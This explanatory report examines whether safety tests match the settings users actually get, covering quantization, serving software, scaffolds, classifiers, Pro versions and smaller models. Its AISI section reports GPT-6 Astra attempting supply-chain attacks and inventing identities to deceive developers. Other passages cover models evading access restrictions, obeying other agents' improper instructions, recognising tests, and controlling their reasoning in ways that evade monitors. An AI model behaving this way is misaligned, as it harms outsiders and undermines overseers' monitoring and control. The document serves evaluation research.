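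Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so somebody who tested the same models through the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code got worse results. Many of Anthropic's own staff were in a similar position because they used a different build from the public one. The company now plans to have more of them use the exact public version. As in 2025, it published no measurement of how the changes affected safety.

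### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and offer it as a service. The developer may have tested its own installation carefully, but each host chooses its own software, settings and numerical precision.

Artificial Analysis compared companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It ran the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 32 times on each service at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced the median scores, first on 15 August and again five days later:

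| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

The gap between Azure and the leaders on 15 August amounts to four of the competition's 30 problems. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. A dangerous-capability test run through Azure that week could have underestimated the model's capabilities without the tester noticing. CompactifAI's low score probably has a different cause, since the company sells heavily compressed versions of open models.

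Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found similar problems with Kimi K2. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that K2 performs inconsistently across hosts, and promotes a free test for comparing them. The test focuses on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software.

An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the gap could be. On the test's 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no formatting errors. The same model, K2, produced 218 valid calls on vLLM. The main cause was the chat template, where vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so K2 often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also garbled some empty messages in the conversation history and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from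 the official format.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors were more directly relevant to safety. K2 sometimes called tools that were not included in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this, and vLLM had no equivalent. A host that downloaded the weights therefore did not get all the controls that Moonshot used on its own servers.

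Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later Kimi K2.6, reports that the company tested infrastructure providers and found "widespread" differences. Its expanded test covers parameter settings, text recognition in images, visual reasoning, mathematics, tool calls and coding. None of these six parts measures refusals, so a host could pass them all and still refuse fewer harmful requests than Moonshot does. Outsiders can also compare a host's outputs statistically with those of the reference weights, but a match in general behaviour wouldn't establish that refusals match too.

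### Does lower precision weaken refusals?

Open models usually store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the space, which makes it popular for laptops and cheap hosting. People who make these copies often check that the answers are still good but assume that the model still refuses the same requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of those, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell 68 points, but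 the model would have passed a quality check because it gained 8 points on a measure of answer quality.

Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on home computers, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models, as did the higher-precision formats up to 8 bits. Lower precision was riskier. In three copies at 2 or 3 bits, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 14 points with little or no loss of answer quality. AI models graded these comparisons, and a second AI judge agreed with the first on 90% of the answers it rechecked and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

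Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller effects that went in both directions. The study compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of three models with their 16-bit originals:

- Llama 3.2 3B became harder to jailbreak at 4 bits. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
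- Qwen2.5 3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own hand labels put the increase at 19 points, but with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

No 8-bit copy changed significantly once Kaya had corrected for the number of comparisons.

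Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B with the same three 4-bit methods, and their results don't agree:

| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | Kadadekar: refusal of harmful requests | Kaya: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Down 23 points (less safe) | Up 1 point (not significant) |
| GPTQ | Down 21 points (less safe) | Down 5 points (safer) |
| Q4_K_M | Less than 3 points either way | Up 2.5 points (not significant) |

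The prompts differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Kaya's other experiments suggest that two copies can also differ because each has its own rounding errors. Kaya took the errors from the 4-bit copies, shuffled them or replaced them with random noise of the same size, and added the result to the original weights. On average, these substitutes hardly changed the refusals. The real errors did, and doubling them roughly doubled the effect. Adding half of the real error to Llama cut its compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed its score on a standard test of how well it predicts text. Knowing that a copy is 4-bit is therefore little help in predicting whether it still refuses what the original refused.

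Servers can also save memory by quantizing the key-value cache, where a model keeps its intermediate results for the text it has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 13.4% |
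| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 18.4% |

Refusals collapsed with a 2-bit cache but hardly changed on average with a 4-bit one. Many individual responses still changed at 4 bits, as GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions had despite a fairly steady average. Mistral 7B complied with 23 of the 114 prompts it had previously refused and began to refuse about 16 others.

### Batching and serving software

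Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the size of a batch can affect rounding in the model's calculations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for prompts that a model refused in one batch setting and answered in another. Automated grading flagged 0.51% of the safety results as changed, but manual review of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes, for a corrected rate of about 0.16%.

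A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than ability. Of the changes it recorded, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The cause also seems fixable. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases, 22 changed again on standard vLLM, but none changed with arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch size.

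The choice of serving program may matter more. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, it changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points. Ollama's hidden defaults also hurt this model's mathematics performance the most, so correctable settings may explain some of the difference.

All of these experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their effect sizes can't be applied to Claude or ChatGPT. But those models can be tested the same way, by sending the same requests to both versions, and this needn't take many requests. Kaya detected Llama's 10-point shift with only 400 prompts. Of these, 54 got a compliant answer only from the original and 13 only from the 4-bit copy.

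## Are models tested with the settings that users get?

Models are often tested with settings that users don't get, and in many cases the testers changed the settings on purpose. To find out what a model can do, they usually give it more time and better tools than an ordinary user has, and they switch off the classifiers. To find out how it tends to behave, they may remove instructions and safeguards that protect users. OpenAI warned in the o1 card that scores in production "may vary slightly" with the system prompt, final parameters and other factors, but some settings change results far more than slightly.

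The GPT-6 Astra card covers a wide range of settings:

| Setting | In tests of GPT-6 Astra | In the public product |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Maximum for many alignment tests, "Ultra" for the hardest hacking tests, and switched off in a few | Several levels, with no plans to let users switch reasoning off |
| Web access | On in some hacking tests, off in others | Depends on the product; some agents have their own browser |
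| Protective instructions | Absent from the deception tests; both present and absent in the workplace tests | Present by default in OpenAI's own products |
| Safety training | Normal version, plus a helpful-only version for some biology tests | Normal version |
| Classifiers | Off for refusal, jailbreak and many capability tests; on for some outside tests | On |

Testers can also get settings wrong by accident. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs.

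### Reasoning effort

Capability tests should use the highest effort, but the effect of effort on a model's tendencies is harder to predict. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra tasks that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable. Astra failed to admit this in its final message 1.6% of the time at maximum effort, and between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time under time limits like those in dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. The time limits made little difference in a test of whether Astra respected warnings and access restrictions. It tried to get round these restrictions and warnings in 15–17% of runs with the time limits, compared with 17.4% at maximum effort.

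Effort can determine which of two models looks more dangerous. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, does better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both generate a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol can use far more tokens, and its best score is 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. Someone who tested both with a low token limit would wrongly conclude that the newer model could reach the higher score.

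AISI has found the same problem more generally in standard tests of agents, which cap the computation an agent can use. Raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A result under one cap may therefore not hold for users who have more computation, including those who pay for "pro" modes.

Astra can be harder to supervise at lower effort, even when nobody has told it to hide anything. At medium effort, it writes much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none, which leaves less for a monitor to read. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, most of Astra's disadvantage disappeared.

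### Tools and web access

Users often have tools that testers leave out for safety. OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline, partly to prevent cheating and to make it harder for the model to escape the test environment. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's own experts used much stronger settings, giving Astra web access, Ultra effort and up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of a task). They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a widely used browser, although that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The targets differed from Irregular's, so the settings may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, Irregular's tests alone would have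 been weaker grounds for giving Astra OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating.

Testing a model with realistic tools can put people outside the test at risk. In summer 2026, AISI gave agents internet access for cybersecurity tests. In a passage quoted by Willison, AISI said that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers". The agents then took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A simulated internet avoids that danger, but the model may notice that it is fake.

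### How much can a scaffold change the score?

METR's 2024 evaluation of o1 is the best-known case of a scaffold that suited a model badly. Tailoring the scaffold to o1 raised performance markedly, but METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be spurious.

More recently, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same support. It scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. The change of harness alone accounted for the difference of 37 percentage points. The benchmark tests capability, so neither score is evidence about refusals or honesty.

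For tendencies, the instructions that come with the scaffold can matter as much as the tools. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval:

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
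|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| With it, as users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's. Astra is safer in both conditions, but its advantage shrinks from 15.4 to 5.0 percentage points under the settings that users get. OpenAI's deception tests may exaggerate Astra's improvement in the same way. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, but OpenAI ran both models without the instructions against deception that it includes in all its own products.

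OpenAI came closer to real conditions in its simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. OpenAI replayed tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, using the production version of Codex and the usual system prompt. Only the tools' responses were simulated. When a model tried to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main weakness is that the tasks came from OpenAI employees, who may use Codex differently from the public.

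A new scaffold can also create situations that the old tests didn't include. When OpenAI launched dots, which run on Astra, it repeated several tests in the new scaffold and got similar results. It also added a test in which the agent handles a series of related tasks while its permissions change. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderate breaches of the agent's permissions, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. Tests that gave the agent one task at a time would not have shown this increase.

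### Lower bounds and upper bounds

OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, since a failure may only mean that the scaffold or budget was too weak. A developer that wants to show a model is safe to release needs the opposite, an estimate of the most that anyone could get out of it. METR's judgement about spurious failures offers a rough way to make one. Suppose a model completes 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If it had succeeded every time a spurious problem stopped it, its score would have been:

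*40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%*

The real figure could be lower, because a model that gets past a faulty tool call may fail at the next step. It could also be higher if a better scaffold helps with the genuine failures. But if the danger threshold were 60%, a developer that looked only at the 40% figure would release the model with more confidence than the evidence supports.

A lower bound on a model's ability is enough when it already exceeds the threshold. OpenAI could rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity based on what the model had done. In biology, OpenAI had to argue from low scores. The result closest to the threshold came from a test in which Astra predicted how well variants of a viral shell would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600, so a better method that added 0.072 would have taken it to the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Astra may be no better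 at this task, or something in the test may be limiting both models' scores.

Testers can make an upper estimate more convincing by increasing the budget until scores stop rising and trying several scaffolds. They can't prove that nobody will find a better method, so a developer also needs a margin between the best score and the threshold. That margin should reflect how much scaffolds have changed scores on similar tasks.

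### Safety training on or off

Evaluators can correct a capability score for refusals in more than one way. Astra's scores on the 60-question laboratory test, before and after OpenAI's adjustment, correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 errors.

OpenAI counted all 16 refused questions as correct, which gave 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out when it tests Astra. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both results are above the 80% threshold, but SecureBio's method assumes that Astra would do as well on the questions it refused as on the rest. If the refused questions are easier for Astra, the method understates its ability. OpenAI's method can't understate it in this way, so it is the safer choice for a release decision.

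The correction mattered less on OpenAI's three other tests of practical laboratory skill, where it added between 4 and 15 percentage points but did not move any score across its threshold.

### Classifiers off: AISI's tests of Astra

Tests with the classifiers off usually make the public product look less safe than it is. For example, in Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted some malicious requests that fallback might have kept from reaching it in the public service.

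SecureBio measured Astra's biological capabilities with the classifiers off, then measured refusals on a version with safeguards. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests.

AISI ran its best-known test of Astra only without classifiers. Before the model's release, AISI put it in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool and website. Astra sometimes attacked the supply chain by trying to plant malicious code in software that others would use. It invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it first made useful contributions to win their trust.

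Accounts of this test give different figures:

| Where the figure appears | Instructions about the internet | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | Not mentioned | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) |
| OpenAI's system card | More clearly out of bounds | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Press reports of AISI's later findings | Not specified for the headline figure | 29.2% of runs |

The last figure comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which reports 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5, so that 0% is weaker evidence than it looks.

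Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12.0% and 29.2%, because a result from 499 runs has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. A stricter definition doesn't seem to explain it either, since the higher figure counts only completed attacks. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from different scenarios or settings. Until AISI or OpenAI reconciles the two figures, it's best to quote each one with its source and conditions.

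These figures don't measure how often Astra attacks outsiders in ChatGPT. AISI chose situations that were likely to provoke the behaviour and switched off classifiers designed to block it. A clearer instruction cut the rate by a factor of about 30. AISI's automated replies may also have affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and a real user might have refused, but the automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

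The results do show that Astra's training was not enough to keep it within bounds, so the public product depends partly on other safeguards. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for misbehaviour and can pause or end a conversation. But the monitor runs while the agent is acting, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the conversation is stopped. Rerunning AISI's simulation with all the safeguards on would show how often they stop an attack in time.

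In December 2026, AISI published a capability test, again run without the public safeguards. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 76%, at the 95% confidence level.

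This result could understate what the models can do and overstate what an attacker could achieve with the public product. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI considers the results a minimum measure of the models' capabilities, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders, that AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An attacker using the public version would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

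### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest tested effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that effort level, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. In the replay of staff coding tasks, the figure for Astra was 9.6%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain Astra's better result in the replay.

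### Testing the released product

Some weaknesses appear only in the complete product. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

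CAISI first thought the product's other defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Neither a test of the model alone nor a conventional security check of the software would have exposed the whole attack.

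## Do system cards cover the smaller, "pro" and fine-tuned versions?

OpenAI's system cards cover these versions unevenly. OpenAI usually tests its smaller models separately, though not with every test it runs on the flagship. For "pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer, it has mostly relied on the standard model's results. Customers fine-tune their own versions after OpenAI publishes a card, so the card can't describe them.

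### "Pro" versions without their own cards

In December 2024, thezvi could only assume that o1 pro had the same risk ratings as o1, and he doubted that METR had tested the pro version. METR had found that o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. Thezvi thought that o1, especially o1 pro, might soon match people given four hours or more.

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card and referred readers to the o3 card because both versions used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card, as its name implies, should cover more than the underlying model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so.

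OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in its *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with "parallel test time compute", meaning the model works on the same question along several lines at once. OpenAI called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro version and did not repeat the tests. It made an exception for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was already near the "High" risk threshold and more computation might raise its score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi's review of the card, argues that OpenAI should instead run its dangerous-capability tests on the pro version whenever it has time.

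The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) for the Thinking model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author wrote that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought it was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They made the same complaint about missing safety tests for GPT-5.2 Pro.

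They had noticed the gap by accident. While preparing another evaluation, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. They looked for official results to compare with theirs and found none.

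A reader replied that Pro versions seemed to be the standard weights inside a scaffold that makes several attempts and picks the best. On that view, OpenAI's safety checks on the standard model should already establish that it is safe in any scaffold, including a malicious one. The reader also quoted OpenAI's earlier statement about o3-pro. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably a scaffold and that others had raised the problem before them. They kept their main recommendation that a small independent team should test such systems soon after release. They also thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers and other safeguards covered it.

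Seven weeks later, OpenAI published scores for a Pro version in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card again treats the standard model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

### When does the proxy argument hold?

Using the standard model's score for a Pro version is reasonable if the score is already above the danger threshold, since OpenAI will apply the stronger safeguards anyway. It is also reasonable if the score is so far below the threshold that extra computation could not plausibly close the gap. Between these cases, OpenAI needs to measure the gain. Two of its biology results for GPT-5.5 show why:

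| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A 30% jump from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 30.97% |

On the first test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above the expert baseline and GPT-5.5 scored below it. If OpenAI used the same 60 questions that it later used for Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro got 49 right, one more than the baseline. The result didn't affect GPT-5.5's rating because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. For a model rated below High, the same scores could have changed the rating.

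On the biochemistry test, moving from GPT-5.5 to its Pro version added about five times as many points as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI measures the jump in percentage points, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro's rise of 8.29 well below 30. But "a jump in score of 30%" could also mean a relative increase:

*(39.26 − 30.97) ÷ 30.97 ≈ 27%*

By that reading, the standard model's increase is about 4%, while the Pro version comes close to the level at which OpenAI had planned to investigate further.

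Extra computation doesn't always help this much. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* reports that the model scored 147 on Epoch's general capability index, the same as an OpenAI model released on 16 April 2025, which appears to be o3. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, o3-pro scored 59% and the earlier model 61%. OpenAI's decision to rely on the o3 card therefore looks better now than it could have to readers at the time, although a general index can miss a gain in one dangerous field.

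A Pro mode's gain probably depends on how easily the system can recognise a correct answer. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 suggest a rough maximum. On expert-level hacking tasks, the model succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts but solved 90.5% of tasks at least once in five attempts. A Pro mode that made five attempts and always picked a successful one would therefore gain about 24 percentage points. That is plausible in hacking, where the system can run an attack and see whether it works. Nobody can check advice about a failed laboratory experiment so quickly, so a Pro mode might select a wrong answer even when one of its attempts was right.

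Some tests already allow for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so the result is a fairly good proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI also skipped its hacking puzzles for Pro because the standard model already scored near the maximum.

The argument that the same weights must be safe in any scaffold also depends on how thoroughly the developer tested them. If GPT-5.5's weights can score 81.67% with parallel computation, the lower score understated their capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes capability tests at maximum reasoning effort as giving an upper bound, but that is true only if combining several such attempts doesn't improve the result.

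### Does a Pro version refuse as often?

OpenAI generally uses the proxy argument for refusals too, and here the effect could go either way. Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests, and its Pro mode writes eight independent answers to each one. The chance that at least one of them complies is:

*1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%*

If the system favours the fullest and most helpful answer, it could pick the harmful one whenever there is one, and the refusal rate would fall from 97% to 78%. If it follows the majority, it would almost never comply. Both changes should be smaller in practice, because answers to the same request are not independent, and a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. Even so, the refusal rate does not depend on the weights alone.

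Pro users may also be furthest from the tested settings. In its August document, OpenAI says it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the product's lowest reasoning setting because most usage happens there. That makes sense for estimating total harm, but it means the published refusal rate was measured at the opposite end of the range from the slowest, most powerful mode, which Pro users pay for.

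The Next Web (2026) reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that paying subscribers would also get a Pro version. The standard model had already reached OpenAI's highest level in cybersecurity, so a higher Pro score could not change that rating. In biology, however, the standard model was close to the provisional "Critical" threshold on the viral-shell test, and Pro's parallel computation might close some of the gap. A separate Pro score would therefore be especially useful on that test.

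### Smaller models in the same family

OpenAI documents its smaller models in several ways:

| Models | Document | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Its own card | A full set of tests |
| Smaller GPT-5 models | The shared GPT-5 card | Results in an appendix |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Its own card | Tests of the model without system-level safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | One shared card | Separate scores on many tests; simulation of ChatGPT traffic for Sol only |
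| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the Astra card | Separate scores on most tests; some tests omitted for Luna |

A shared card can be as informative as separate ones if it gives each model's scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) often does. For example, on a test of hidden instructions in search results and tool outputs, Terra resisted 94.6% of attacks, Sol 91.0% and Luna 89.7%. Terra is the middle model, so a reader could not have inferred this order from the models' size or price.

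One gap is that OpenAI simulated ordinary traffic only for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted violations of its content rules. It estimated, for instance, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. OpenAI said it was still expanding the method and had not used it on other models, so people who choose Luna because it is fast and cheap have no equivalent estimate.

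GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna arrived on 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra. OpenAI tested them against the same fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without the safeguards that surround the models in production. The differences are large:

| Share of jailbreaks resisted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
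| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

In the first row, attacks succeeded about five times as often on Sol as on Astra, and nearly ten times as often on Luna. Applying Astra's figures to "GPT-6" in general would badly underestimate the risk. The smaller GPT-6 models are still much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted only 5.8% of the same high-risk biology prompts, but this comparison favors the new models because OpenAI built the prompt set from attacks designed to break earlier ones.

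Luna's weaker refusals matter more because it scored 49.1% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, close to Sol's 50.6% and far above the warning threshold of 31%. OpenAI treats both models as High in biology and relies on further safeguards to stop harmful answers. It gave GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna. When OpenAI introduced classifiers that read a model's activations, it named Sol and Terra as the models that had them, so Luna may lack them.

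### Can a developer infer that a small model is safe?

OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna. It reasoned that Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High level, and that Sol had not reached the Critical thresholds. This is sensible when the gap is large, but it assumes that a model that does worse on one set of tests will also do worse on a harder set.

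OpenAI's own scores give some reason for caution about using a model's general rank to predict how it will do on each dangerous task. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on the viral-shell test, at 0.534 against 0.528, and on the test of which bat coronaviruses enter which cells, at 0.463 against 0.45. Astra did better on the two other Critical biology tests. Sol's two leads are small enough to be noise, and all the scores were below the thresholds.

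A small new model can also be more capable than a larger old one. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, because it was better at coding and research engineering. OpenAI had rated o1 low for autonomy eight weeks earlier.

Tendencies can vary just as irregularly across the models, so one model's results may not predict another's. In one test, OpenAI placed a message board where a model would find it during a browsing task. The board held instructions, apparently from other agents, to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. Among the runs in which the model found the board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% and GPT-6 Sol in 26%. Astra never carried out the unauthorised action, but Sol did so in 11% of runs. Luna did neither, although it found the board less often.

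Sol is easier to supervise than Astra in one respect, because it has less control over its chain of thought. In OpenAI's test of this control, Sol followed instructions 23.2% of the time and Astra 60.9%, at the same length of reasoning. OpenAI left Luna out of this test, as it had left out small models before.

### Why refusals may not survive distillation

Developers often make small models by distillation. They give a large "teacher" model many prompts, collect its answers, and train a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone.

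The student model learns from the teacher model's responses to the chosen prompts. If these are mostly about mathematics and programming, the teacher will rarely refuse, so the student will have few refusals to copy. The developer can add harmful requests, but the student may then learn to refuse only the obvious ones. A teacher trained against thousands of disguised attacks may recognise the purpose behind an unfamiliar one, but the student might learn to refuse requests containing certain words and miss the same requests phrased differently.

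A test of plain harmful requests would not reveal this weakness. On the severe biology requests in OpenAI's refusal benchmark, Astra and GPT-6 Sol both responded safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%, even though the three models differ greatly under jailbreaks. OpenAI says that Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra, which leaves open whether it distilled them, so these scores can't be attributed to distillation. Still, they show that models in the same family can differ in ways that plain requests don't reveal, so a developer that distils a model should repeat the jailbreak tests on the student.

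It should also check for unnecessary refusals, because a small model that has learned a crude rule can be both less useful and easier to trick. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna avoided excessive refusals on 95.8% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 97.8% for Astra.

### What happens when a customer fine-tunes the model

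Some developers let customers continue a model's training on their own examples. A law firm might do this to teach the model its house style, or a shop might do it to make the model answer like its support staff. This produces new weights that the developer's launch tests did not cover.

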